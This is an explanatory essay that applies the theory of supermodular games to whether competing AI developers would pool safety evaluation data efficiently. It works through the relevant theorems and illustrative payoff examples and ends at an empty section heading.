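# Would AI developers share safety evaluation data efficiently? What the theory of supermodular games predicts

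## The question and the argument to be tested

AI developers produce safety evaluation data when they test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. A developer might ask a new model for help with a pathogen or a cyberattack and grade the answers. It might also pay people to attack the model (red-teaming), for instance by disguising a forbidden request until the model complies. The data include the prompts, attacks, test items, transcripts and results.

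Developers keep much of their safety evaluation data to themselves. They could instead put it into a pool, a common store that several developers contribute to and draw from. Whether they would contribute as much as would be good for them is a question for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The common answer is that AI safety is a public good, so each developer will leave too much of the work to others. The theory of supermodular games, in which each player has more reason to act when others act, gives a conflicting answer. It seems to imply that there is a stable outcome in which everyone contributes a lot, and that everyone prefers it to the other stable outcomes.

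### What contributing brings and what it costs

A second developer can use the data because its own model probably has some of the same faults. An attack that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's, perhaps after small changes, and a good set of virology questions can test any model that can read them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several benefits for developers: joint testing catches faults that one developer would miss, shared incident reports help developers avoid repeating each other's mistakes, and exchanging methods saves duplicate work. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that collaborative red-teaming spreads the cost of a good red team over several developers, including small ones that might otherwise have none.

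Safety evaluation data costs almost nothing to copy, but producing it takes specialist staff and computing time. A lab that has already run its tests has paid for that work, so the remaining drawback of sharing is disclosure. The transcripts show where the lab's model fails, which is useful to attackers and embarrassing in front of customers. They may also contain trade secrets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes anonymising and aggregating incident reports so that organisations can share them without exposing proprietary information about their models. It also lists incentives to participate among the projects that still need work.

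Another drawback of contributing data is that it helps competitors. A record of a model finding serious software flaws is also evidence of how capable the model is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) analyses a lab whose public warning may lead a competitor to speed up its research. Felstead adds that fear of antitrust action may deter labs from cooperating, even where that fear has little basis in law.

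### Terms from game theory

Developer i's contribution, x_i, is the amount of evaluation data it produces and puts into the pool. A larger x_i is a higher strategy. The examples below use two imaginary labs, A and B.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | A set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone | Each lab shares 100 transcripts, and neither would do better with more or fewer while the other stays at 100 |
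| Positive spillover | One player's higher strategy raises another player's payoff, while that other player's own choice stays the same | Lab B uploads a new attack, and Lab A fixes the same hole without paying to find it |
| Strategic complements | A player's extra gain from doing more rises when others do more | Lab B uploads a set of test questions, and Lab A's next batch of transcripts on them becomes more informative to Lab A |
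| Strategic substitutes | A player's extra gain from doing more falls when others do more | Lab B has already found the attack that Lab A was about to look for |
| Free riding | Contributing less because others' contributions already supply the benefit | Lab A halves its red team because Lab B's uploads cover the ground |
| Pareto-dominance | One outcome dominates another if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off | Compared with 100 transcripts each, 200 each helps Lab A and leaves Lab B no worse off |
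| Pareto efficiency | No possible outcome, equilibrium or not, Pareto-dominates this one | Every change that would help Lab A would now hurt Lab B |
| Underprovision | Total contributions lie below the efficient level | Each lab shares 100 transcripts, though both would be better off at 200 each |

A spillover is the effect of one lab's effort on how well off another lab is. Whether the labs' efforts are complements or substitutes depends on how one lab's effort changes what the other gains from its next unit of effort. Lab B's uploads can make Lab A much better off and also reduce Lab A's incentive to upload anything.

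Pareto efficiency is also a weaker standard than the word "efficient" suggests. It does not require a fair division of the work, and it is defined only by the players' payoffs. An outcome can therefore be efficient for the developers while the public, which is not a player, bears more risk than it would accept.

### The public-good view

A public good, such as a stable climate, is one that people can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be kept from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this idea to AI. A company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all the benefit, and each actor may invest too little because it expects to benefit from others' investments. When many actors reason this way, total investment falls short.

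The view has prominent supporters, and Blomquist and colleagues collect several statements of it from 2024. Senior Chinese and Western scientists, meeting in Venice as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, declared that the world should recognise AI safety as a global public good. A Chinese report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai had the phrase in its title. The United Nations' advisory body on AI used similar language about pooled scientific knowledge.

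Other writers also expect too little safety work, for somewhat different reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have too little incentive to prevent harms that fall on third parties, and that a company risks losing market share if it delays a release for more testing. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, predicts systematic underinvestment in preparing for failures of prevention, because the benefits of preparation are diffuse and its costs are concentrated. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) had already warned that competitive pressure could lead companies to underinvest in safety even if each would prefer to release safe systems.

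Of these explanations, only the one about benefiting from others' investments involves developers relying on each other's work. Harm to third parties would cause underinvestment even if there were only one developer.

The label "public good" also fits a pool imperfectly. A pool that only contributors may read is what economists call a club good, something that does not run out but that its owners can stop people from using. Blomquist and colleagues give academic journals as an example. A lab that contributes nothing loses access to the pool, which gives labs a reason to contribute that a true public good does not. The lower risk of a catastrophe is still public, because it benefits contributors and non-contributors alike.

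### The contrary hope

The OpenAI article of 2019 also gives some reason for optimism. It argues that developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that their competitors will do the same, so both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is more optimistic. It says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property.

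Supermodular games turn this hope into something that one can check. In such a game the strategies have an order from low to high, the players' choices are strategic complements, and the parts of each player's own strategy reinforce one another as well. (A lab that decides separately how many attacks and how many test items to share has a strategy with two parts.) Nobody appears to have published the full argument for a pool of evaluation data, but it would need four premises:

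1. Contributions are strategic complements. The game then has a largest equilibrium, in which every developer contributes at least as much as in any other equilibrium.
2. Spillovers are positive. Every developer then likes the largest equilibrium at least as much as every other equilibrium, which makes it the Pareto-best equilibrium.
3. The Pareto-best equilibrium is efficient.
4. Developers will reach it.

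If all four hold, developers would share evaluation data efficiently with nobody forcing them to.

The two steps that begin with "then" are theorems, given some technical conditions. The rest of the argument depends on facts about evaluation data, markets and how developers behave. The premise that contributions reinforce one another could be true of test items and false of attacks. The premise that spillovers are positive depends partly on competition. If Lab B's extra testing improves its product enough to take customers from Lab A, Lab A may lose more than it gains from the pool. Developers might also fail to reach the best equilibrium. Suppose there is one equilibrium in which each lab shares zero transcripts and another in which each shares 200. Both labs may prefer the second and still share nothing, because neither gains by being the only one to share.

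The claim that the best equilibrium is efficient is false in general. It is also separate from the claims before it, though it sounds like a restatement of them.

### Underprovision without free riding

Developers can share too little safety evaluation data not only when their contributions are substitutes and they free-ride, but also when their contributions are complements, meaning that each developer wants to contribute more when the others do. This is because a developer deciding how much to contribute weighs its own gains and losses but not the gains to others.

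In this example, constructed for illustration, each lab contributes either a little or a lot. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B contributes a little | Lab B contributes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A contributes a little | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Lab A contributes a lot | −2, 2 | 1, 1 |

When Lab B contributes a little, Lab A loses 2 by switching from a little to a lot. When Lab B contributes a lot, Lab A loses only 1 by the same switch, so contributions are complements. Spillovers are also positive, because Lab B's switch to a lot raises Lab A's payoff from 0 to 2 if Lab A contributes a little, and from −2 to 1 if it contributes a lot. But each lab always does better by contributing a little, so the only equilibrium is for both to do that. Because it is the only equilibrium, it is also the largest and the Pareto-best, and the labs would have no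 trouble finding it. It is still inefficient, since both labs would get 1 instead of 0 if both contributed a lot.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and many writers would also call it free riding. The narrower meaning of free riding is worth keeping because the two problems respond differently to outside help. Suppose a government institute adds its own test results to the pool. Developers will tend to contribute less in response if contributions are substitutes, and more if they are complements.

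Both patterns appear in recent models of AI competition. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find free riding in the narrow sense, where firms may delay entering a market in order to learn from their rivals' experiments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a pattern closer to the table above, though it concerns the speed of research and not data. In its baseline, every lab devotes 50% of its resources to research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, the level the labs would choose if they coordinated, its rivals also cut theirs, to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57%, but this drop is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

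### The nearest published models

As of December 2026, no published paper appears to model competing AI developers that pool evaluation data. An answer has to combine established theorems about supermodular games with models of related problems, and its reliability depends largely on how well those models fit this case.

The closest model is in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* by Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), who have in mind hospitals and research groups that cannot pay each other for data. Participant i collects x_i samples at a cost of c_i each and ends up with access to t_i samples, including its own. Its payoff is b_i(t_i) − c_i x_i, where the benefit b_i grows by less with each additional sample. If everyone could see all the data, participants would be tempted to let others collect it. Hakim and colleagues therefore study a contract under which each pair swaps data one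 for one, up to the size of the smaller collection. A participant with 50 samples and another with 80 would each receive 50.

Under that contract, the largest equilibrium is efficient, but this result does not cover open pools. It also assumes that all data points are interchangeable, that no two participants collect the same one, and that nobody's benefit depends on how well the others do. These assumptions suit patient records better than red-teaming, where two teams may well find the same attack, an attack and a test item serve different purposes, and the labs compete for the same customers.

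*Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) does include rivalry. Its players publish on an online platform, and their work feeds the AI tools that other creators use. Each creator's effort raises the quality of the others' work and makes their effort more productive. If the platform rewards each creator with a fixed share of that creator's own quality, the game has a Pareto-best equilibrium. If the platform gives all the attention to the best creator, or divides it in proportion to relative quality, some versions of the game have no equilibrium in which each creator settles on a definite level of effort. The guarantee of a Pareto-best equilibrium depends on separating each player's reward from its rivals' performance, which a market for AI models does not do.

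*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) is the closest in subject matter, because it models safety investment as data collection, with red-teaming as one of the methods. An AI provider gathers data that make its model safer for all the firms that build products on it. The provider may gather too little data, because the fees it negotiates do not fully compensate it for the value it creates. However, the paper's main model has only one provider, so there is no rival to share data with.

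## Supermodular games and their largest equilibrium

The hope for a large shared pool of safety evaluation data starts from the theorem that games with strategic complements have a largest equilibrium, under some technical conditions. Donald Topkis proved the original version in 1979. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) then showed in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* that it covers many economic situations, including bank runs, where each withdrawal gives other depositors more reason to withdraw.

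The proof has two steps. First, complementarity means that each developer's best choice rises or stays the same when others contribute more. Second, when best choices respond this way, the game has a highest and a lowest equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a combination of choices that no developer would gain by changing alone.

### Ordering the strategies

A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Formally, it is a relation ≥ with three properties: x ≥ x for every x; if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z; and if x ≥ y and y ≥ x, then x = y. Suppose a lab's strategy is the number of attacks and the number of test items it shares. One strategy is higher than another only if it is at least as high in both numbers. Sharing 50 attacks and 20 test items, written (50, 20), is then higher than (30, 20), but neither higher nor lower than (30, 40).

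A lattice is a partially ordered set in which any two elements x and y have a least upper bound, the join x ∨ y, and a greatest lower bound, the meet x ∧ y. The join of (50, 20) and (30, 40) is (50, 40), and their meet is (30, 20). A lattice is complete if every collection of its elements, even an infinite one, has both bounds within the set. The contributions from 0 to 10 form a complete lattice, but they do not if the endpoints are excluded, because there is then no highest contribution.

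This requirement can realistically fail, for example when a lab has a fixed number of staff hours to divide between attacks and test items. The lab could spend all its hours on either one, but it has no strategy that is at least as high as both of those. Its options are like the pairs of numbers whose sum is at most 1, which Milgrom and Roberts give as a simple example of a set that is not a lattice. Che, Kim and Kojima (2026), in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, show that most of the theory holds under a weaker condition, but even their version requires each player to have a highest strategy. The theory therefore applies better to a lab that can expand its testing than to one that must split a fixed budget.

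### Complementarity as an inequality

A function f on a lattice is supermodular if, for all x and y,

f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x ∧ y) + f(x ∨ y).

With the strategies above, this becomes f(50, 40) − f(30, 40) ≥ f(50, 20) − f(30, 20). This means 20 extra attacks are worth at least as much to a lab that shares 40 test items as to a lab that shares 20. If a strategy is a single number, the inequality always holds, because the join and meet of two numbers are the same two numbers.

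Increasing differences apply the same idea across players. Write x₋ᵢ for the contributions of everyone except developer i, and uᵢ for developer i's payoff. The payoff has increasing differences if, for any two contributions xᵢ ≥ xᵢ′, the gain

uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ)

never falls when x₋ᵢ rises. This is the exact form of strategic complements.

Topkis also gave an easy test for smooth payoffs. If each variable ranges over its own interval, f is supermodular exactly when ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair of different variables. These cross-partial derivatives measure how the return on one variable changes as another increases. The test does not restrict ∂²f/∂xᵢ², so returns to a lab's own effort can rise or fall as that effort increases.

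A lab's payoff can fail to be supermodular when the same staff produce both attacks and test items. Suppose producing *a* attacks and *q* test items costs (*a* + *q*)²/2. Each extra attack then raises the cost of the next test item, which adds −1 to the payoff's cross-partial. The payoff is supermodular only if the benefits of combining attacks and test items add at least +1.

### The four conditions

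Milgrom and Roberts call a game supermodular if it meets four conditions for every player. They also give a version of these conditions for smooth payoffs that is simpler to check.

| Condition | General form | Form for smooth payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A1: strategies | The player's strategies form a complete lattice | Each part of the strategy ranges over a closed interval |
| A2: continuity | The payoff has an upper limit, is continuous in the others' strategies, and never drops suddenly at the end of a converging sequence of the player's own strategies | The payoff is twice continuously differentiable |
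| A3: own strategy | The payoff is supermodular in the player's own strategy | Cross-partials between parts of the player's own strategy are at least zero |
| A4: other players | The payoff has increasing differences in the player's own strategy and the others' strategies | Cross-partials between the player's own strategy and the others' strategies are at least zero |

A game can be supermodular without positive spillovers. An arms race can be supermodular even though each player is worse off when the others arm more.

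Example A, constructed for illustration, meets all four. Labs A and B each choose a contribution between 0 and 10, and lab i's payoff when the other lab contributes xⱼ is

uᵢ = xᵢ + xⱼ + xᵢxⱼ/4 − xᵢ²/2.

The lab benefits from its own data and from the other lab's, and the term xᵢxⱼ/4 makes each lab's data more useful when the other contributes more. The last term is the cost. The cross-partial is 1/4, so contributions are complements, and A3 holds because each strategy is a single number.

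### Why best replies rise

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the others do. By Topkis's monotonicity theorem, a player's highest and lowest best replies in a supermodular game never fall when the others' strategies rise.

The argument is short when strategies are single numbers. Let h be Lab A's highest best reply before Lab B raises its contribution, and let l be any lower contribution. Before the increase, moving from l to h cannot have hurt Lab A, because h was a best reply. By increasing differences, the same move is worth at least as much after the increase. So no contribution below h can do better than h, and Lab A's highest best reply is still at least h.

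*Supermodular Games* (Yildiz, 2024) gives the general proof for strategies with several parts. Let x be a best reply when the others contribute more and x′ a best reply when they contribute less. Then x ∨ x′ is also a best reply when the others contribute more, and x ∧ x′ is also a best reply when they contribute less. If either claim were false, adding the payoff comparisons would contradict the inequality that defines supermodularity.

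Condition A3 is needed here. Suppose Lab B's uploads make Lab A's attacks more informative, so Lab A wants to run more of them. If its attacks and test items compete for the same staff, Lab A may cut its test items to free up staff. Its strategy as a whole then does not count as having risen, because one part went up and the other went down.

In Example A, lab i's payoff is highest where 1 + xⱼ/4 − xᵢ = 0, so its best reply is 1 + xⱼ/4. This best reply rises from 1 to 3.5 as the other lab's contribution rises from 0 to 10.

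### From rising best replies to a largest equilibrium

Let f be the function that takes a list of everyone's contributions and returns everyone's best replies, choosing the highest when there are ties. If f(x) = x, nobody gains by changing their contribution alone, so x is a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no player chooses at random. By Topkis's theorem, f is increasing.

Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that an increasing function from a complete lattice to itself has at least one fixed point, meaning an x with f(x) = x, and that it has a largest and a smallest one. His proof for the largest runs as follows:

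1. Collect every x for which f(x) ≥ x. For the labs, these are the lists of contributions at which each lab's highest best reply is at least what it now contributes. The list of zeros is one of them.
2. Let u be the least upper bound of the collection. For every x in it, u ≥ x, so f(u) ≥ f(x) ≥ x. This makes f(u) an upper bound too, and since u is the least one, f(u) ≥ u.
3. Apply f to both sides, which gives f(f(u)) ≥ f(u). So f(u) belongs to the collection, and therefore u ≥ f(u).
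4. Together, f(u) ≥ u and u ≥ f(u) give f(u) = u, so u is an equilibrium. Every other equilibrium belongs to the collection, so none has any developer contributing more than it does at u.

The same argument turned upside down, with the lowest best replies, gives the smallest equilibrium.

The proof does not require concavity, the assumption that each extra unit of a player's own effort brings less than the one before. Many other existence proofs need a similar assumption to stop best replies from jumping. Red-teaming may well produce such jumps, because if a lab must hire a whole team before it can run any attacks, its best reply could go from zero to 40 transcripts once the pool is large enough to make the team worthwhile.

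Upward jumps in a lab's best reply do not prevent an equilibrium from existing. If two labs are identical, we can plot one lab's best reply against the other's contribution, and an equilibrium in which both contribute the same amount lies where this curve meets the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because a contribution cannot be below zero, and ends on or below it, because a contribution cannot exceed the maximum. It could miss the diagonal only by jumping down across it, which cannot happen in a supermodular game.

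Topkis showed in 1979 that supermodular games have a largest and a smallest equilibrium, as Yu (2024) recounts in *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games*. Topkis also gave methods for computing equilibria. Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, extended the analysis of how equilibria are ordered to payoffs that need not be quasiconcave (a weaker condition than concavity). Zhou (1994), in *The set of Nash equilibria of a supermodular game is a complete lattice*, gave a proof of the result in its title. Yu found that this proof relies on a false statement about topology and supplied a corrected, more general proof.

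Because the equilibria form a complete lattice, any group of them has a lowest equilibrium that lies above them all. This equilibrium may lie strictly above their join. For example, if Lab A contributes a lot in one equilibrium and Lab B contributes a lot in another, combining the two high contributions need not give an equilibrium, but in some equilibrium both labs contribute at least that much.

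### Finding the equilibrium of Example A

Labs that repeatedly switch to their best replies converge to the largest equilibrium if they start at their highest possible contributions, and to the smallest if they start at their lowest. The middle column shows what each lab in Example A contributes when both start at 10 and each repeatedly switches to its best reply to the other's last contribution. The right-hand column shows the same process starting from 0.

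| Round | Starting from 10 | Starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.469 | 1.313 |
| 4 | 1.367 | 1.328 |
| 5 | 1.342 | 1.332 |
| Limit | 4/3 | 4/3 |

The gap between the columns shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, because each lab changes its contribution by a quarter of any change in the other's. The two limits coincide, so the largest equilibrium is also the smallest, and therefore the only one. In a simple class of symmetric games with smooth best replies, several equilibria arise only if complementarity is strong enough for the slope of the best reply to exceed 1 at one of them (Vives 2007, *Games of Strategic Complementarities*). In Example A the slope is always 1/4.

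The table also shows what two careful labs could work out without trial and error. Lab B contributes at most 10, so Lab A always does better at 3.5 than at anything higher. By the same reasoning, Lab A always does better at 1 than at anything lower. If each lab knows that the other will stay between 1 and 3.5, it can narrow its own choice to between 1.25 and 1.875. Continuing this reasoning down the table rules out every contribution except 4/3.

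Milgrom and Roberts proved that in every supermodular game, the largest and smallest equilibria bound all the strategies that survive such elimination. The survivors include every rationalizable strategy. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will play, and that belief allows them only strategies they could justify in the same way. The forecast that developers will contribute no more than in the largest equilibrium therefore holds even if they are not in equilibrium, as long as they understand the game and assume that the others do too.

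### Example B: sharing as all or nothing

In Example B, also constructed for illustration, three labs each choose whether to share their evaluation data. A lab's payoff depends on k, the number of other labs that share.

| Other labs sharing (k) | Payoff from not sharing | Payoff from sharing | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | +1 |

The gain from sharing rises with k, so the labs' choices are complements. There are only four kinds of outcome to check:

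- If none share, a lab that started to would lose 3, so this is an equilibrium.
- If one shares, it would gain 3 by stopping.
- If two share, each of them would gain 1 by stopping, and the third lab would gain 1 by joining them.
- If all share, a lab that stopped would lose 1, so this is an equilibrium.

"None share" is the smallest equilibrium and "all share" is the largest. There are no other pure-strategy equilibria, so a pool that only some developers contribute to cannot last. This fits a general result in the survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024). When the players are interchangeable, each strategy is a single number, and complementarity is strict, all players choose the same strategy in every pure equilibrium.

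The labs could also choose at random. If each shares with probability 3/4, each expects 1.5 others to share, and the expected gain from sharing is exactly zero. No lab can then gain by changing its strategy, so this is also an equilibrium. It must lie between the two pure equilibria, because Che and colleagues prove that the extreme pure equilibria bound the mixed ones, even when payoffs are not continuous.

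Eliminating bad strategies rules out nothing in Example B. A lab does best to share if the other two share and not to share if neither does, so it could defend either choice. The largest and smallest equilibria are also the highest and lowest outcomes the game allows. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that in some games such bounds are "so wide that our result is of little help".

### When the reasons to contribute grow

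Economists use the term monotone comparative statics for results about the direction in which choices move when circumstances change. Milgrom and Roberts proved one for supermodular games. Let t be some feature of the environment, such as a subsidy, that increases each player's return from a higher strategy. Then the largest and smallest equilibria never fall when t rises. This follows from the argument in Tarski's proof, because a higher t raises best replies, so more lists of contributions satisfy f(x) ≥ x, and their least upper bound cannot fall.

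Test results from a government institute have this effect if they are as useful to the labs as each other's data. If the institute adds 2 units in Example A, each lab's best reply becomes 1 + (xⱼ + 2)/4, and the equilibrium rises from 4/3 to 2. Each lab would have added 0.5 if the other had stayed at 4/3, but it adds 0.67 because it also responds to the other's increase. Vives (2007) calls this a multiplier effect. The full change equals the direct effect divided by one minus the slope of the best reply, or 0.5 ÷ 0.75 in this example.

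In Example B, "never fall" guarantees little. Suppose a funder pays a grant to each lab that shares. A grant of 2 reduces the loss from being the only lab to share from 3 to 1, but "none share" is still an equilibrium. That equilibrium disappears only when the grant exceeds 3, and the smallest equilibrium then jumps to "all share". A funder that saw a grant of 2 have no effect could easily and wrongly conclude that a grant of 3.5 would have none either.

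The result also covers only the largest and smallest equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium of Example B, a grant of 1 lowers the probability of sharing from 3/4 to 1/2. The grant makes sharing more attractive, so the labs are indifferent only if they expect less sharing from one another. This equilibrium is probably not a good guide to behaviour. Vives and Vravosinos report that, in strictly supermodular games, equilibria in which two or more players randomise are unstable under a broad range of learning processes.

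### Weaker conditions and private information

Some of these results hold even when contributions are not quite complements, because the proofs depend only on whether a higher strategy gives a higher payoff, not on how much higher. In 1994 Milgrom and Chris Shannon replaced increasing differences with a weaker condition called single crossing, under which a higher strategy that is better when others do little is also better when they do more. Suppose a lab gains 2 from sharing when nobody else shares and 1 when another lab does. Its gain falls, so the choices are substitutes as increasing differences defines them. But the lab shares in both cases, so its best reply never drops.

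Vives and Vravosinos point out that single crossing may not hold once payoffs are added together, as they are when a lab averages over outcomes it cannot predict. Increasing differences still hold after addition, so a supermodular game remains supermodular when players have private information about their own payoffs, as Milgrom and Roberts report. This property is useful for evaluation data because a lab is unlikely to know what red-teaming costs its competitors or how much they gain from the pool.

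### How much complementarity predicts on its own

Whoever builds the model partly chooses which strategies count as higher. Milgrom and Roberts discuss two oil firms with neighbouring tracts of land. If one firm drills early, the other learns for free whether there is likely to be oil, so it has more reason to wait. The firms' early drilling decisions are therefore strategic substitutes. But the game becomes supermodular if "higher" means more early drilling for one firm and less for the other.

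The theorems then apply in full, and there is a largest equilibrium, in which the first firm does the most early drilling and the second does the least. Exploratory drilling is much like red-teaming, and two labs whose attacks were substitutes could also have a "largest equilibrium" in which one lab does most of the work. Reversing one player's order to make the game supermodular also depends on there being two players. Yildiz notes that a standard model of firms choosing how much to produce, in which outputs are substitutes, is supermodular with two firms if one firm's order is reversed, but cannot be made supermodular with three or more.

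Echenique (2001) shows in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities* that, if any order on a game's outcomes is allowed, every game with at least two pure equilibria has an order under which best replies rise. He ranks one equilibrium lowest and another highest, and places all other outcomes between them without ranking those against each other. A game with a single pure equilibrium also has such an order, subject to some technical qualifications, if repeated best replies never cycle. Saying only that a game has strategic complementarities therefore rules out very little.

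Vives and Vravosinos add that such an order is of little practical use, because one must know the equilibria before constructing it. Echenique still regards complementarity as a valuable tool when it comes with more structure, which can come from predictions about how equilibria respond to a change in circumstances. He gives examples of responses that complementarity could not explain under any order.

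For a pool of evaluation data, the extra structure is that "higher" always means contributing more data, for every developer. With that meaning fixed, complementarity is a claim about developers' payoffs that could be false. If it is true, the largest equilibrium is the one with the most sharing, but the amount shared depends on the payoffs. In that equilibrium, the labs share all their data in Example B and 4/3 out of a possible 10 in Example A.

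## Why the best equilibrium is usually not efficient

The largest equilibrium has the most sharing, but labs care about their payoffs, not how much data is shared. Whether they prefer this equilibrium to the others depends on spillovers. Milgrom and Roberts give a condition under which every player does prefer it, but they point out that some outcome that is not an equilibrium is often even better for everyone.

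### The welfare theorem

Take two equilibria of a supermodular game, y and z, where every lab contributes at least as much in y as in z. Let 0 be lab i's lowest possible contribution. Theorem 7 of Milgrom and Roberts states that if uᵢ(0, x₋ᵢ) never falls when x₋ᵢ rises, lab i is at least as well off in y as in z. The proof consists of two inequalities:

uᵢ(yᵢ, y₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(zᵢ, y₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ).

The left-hand inequality holds because y is an equilibrium, so lab i cannot gain by switching from yᵢ to zᵢ while the others' contributions stay the same. The right-hand inequality holds because the others contribute more in y, which does not hurt lab i when its own contribution is fixed at zᵢ. Since y can be the largest equilibrium and z any other, the largest equilibrium is the Pareto-best equilibrium if the condition holds for every lab.

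The right-hand inequality concerns spillovers at zᵢ, but the theorem assumes them only at 0. Increasing differences fill the gap. Going from 0 to zᵢ is worth at least as much to lab i when the others contribute more, and rearranging that statement gives

uᵢ(zᵢ, y₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(0, y₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(0, z₋ᵢ).

In words, a lab that contributes zᵢ gains at least as much from the others' extra data as a lab that contributes nothing.

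So we only need to check that a lab that contributes nothing does not lose when others contribute. In an open pool without competition, it gains because it can read everything the others share. In a pool closed to non-contributors, its payoff does not change, which is enough for the theorem. The simple effort model in Vives is like the closed pool. A player's benefit is its own effort multiplied by a function of everyone's average effort, so a player who makes no effort gains nothing from the others. All players still prefer the equilibria with more activity.

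Competition can break the condition, because a lab outside a closed pool may lose customers to the rivals inside it and so be worse off when they contribute more. Every lab might then contribute only because staying out alone would be worse, even if all of them would prefer no pool.

Theorem 7 also has an opposite case. If a lab at its highest contribution loses when others choose higher strategies, the largest equilibrium is the worst one for that lab. Players can therefore disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the oil-drilling game, one firm's early well gives the other free information, so the equilibrium in which the first firm drills early most often is the worst for that firm and the best for the other. Two labs would disagree in the same way about an arrangement in which one of them does most of the red-teaming.

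### Why each lab stops too early

"Pareto-best" here means best among the equilibria, which the usual vocabulary makes easy to forget. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024), a paper on incentive pay, calls the largest equilibrium of a supermodular game with strictly positive spillovers "the unique Pareto Efficient Nash equilibrium". That equilibrium is efficient compared with the other equilibria, but not necessarily compared with all possible outcomes.

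Milgrom and Roberts make the point in a remark after their theorem. If payoffs are smooth and the players' strategies in the largest equilibrium lie below their upper limits, there is an outcome with higher strategies that everyone prefers. The reason is in the first-order condition. If lab i could contribute either slightly more or slightly less, then ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = 0 at the equilibrium. Now let every lab contribute a small extra amount ε. Lab i's payoff changes by approximately

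ε (∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ) = ε Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ,

which is above zero if spillovers are strictly positive. A lab stops where its last unit of data costs as much as it is worth to that lab, so a little more costs it almost nothing on balance. It ignores what the unit is worth to the others. When all the labs go a little further, each of them receives that ignored value from the rest.

The remark holds only if contributions are also above their lower limit, a condition Milgrom and Roberts leave out. Suppose lab i's payoff is xⱼ − 10xᵢ. Then neither lab contributes, and this is efficient, because each unit contributed would lower the contributor's payoff by 10 and raise the other lab's by only 1.

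The derivation does not use complementarity. Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, proved that equilibria are typically inefficient in smooth games of every kind. Except in rare cases that a tiny change in payoffs would eliminate, an equilibrium can be efficient only if at least one player's choice is at a vertex of the set of available choices. When the choice is a single number, a vertex is the top or bottom of its range.

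In Dubey's example, two players place a point in a square. One chooses its horizontal position and the other its vertical position, and each wants the point as close as possible to its own favourite spot. Each player therefore sets its coordinate to match its favourite. If both favourites lie inside the square, the efficient points are those on the straight line between them. The equilibrium is not on that line unless the two favourites share a coordinate.

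### The size of the loss in Example A

Two labs in Example A choose contributions between 0 and 10, and lab i's payoff is xᵢ + xⱼ + xᵢxⱼ/4 − xᵢ²/2. In the only equilibrium, each contributes 4/3. If both contribute the same amount x, each gets

2x − x²/4.

At x = 4/3, each lab's payoff is 20/9, or about 2.22. The payoff is highest when 2 − x/2 = 0, where each lab contributes 4 and gets a payoff of 4. This outcome also has the highest possible total payoff, so no other outcome could help one lab without hurting the other.

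The labs would not stay there on their own. If Lab B contributes 4, Lab A's best reply is 2. By cutting its contribution from 4 to 2, Lab A raises its own payoff from 4 to 6 and lowers Lab B's from 4 to 0.

In this example, stronger complementarity moves the labs further from the efficient level. The table varies the coefficient on xᵢxⱼ, which is 1/4 in Example A, and leaves the rest of the payoff unchanged.

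| Strength of complementarity | Equilibrium contribution | Efficient contribution | Equilibrium payoff | Efficient payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 1.33 | 4 | 2.22 | 4 |
| 2/5 | 1.67 | 10 | 3.06 | 10 |

Stronger complementarity makes the labs contribute more and earn more. But it raises the efficient contribution faster, because each unit also does more for the other lab, and labs ignore that benefit when choosing how much to contribute. The equilibrium gives the labs 75% of the efficient payoff with no complementarity, but 31% at a strength of 2/5. Other payoff functions could behave differently, but this example shows that strong complementarity doesn't guarantee a nearly efficient pool.

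### A payment that closes the gap

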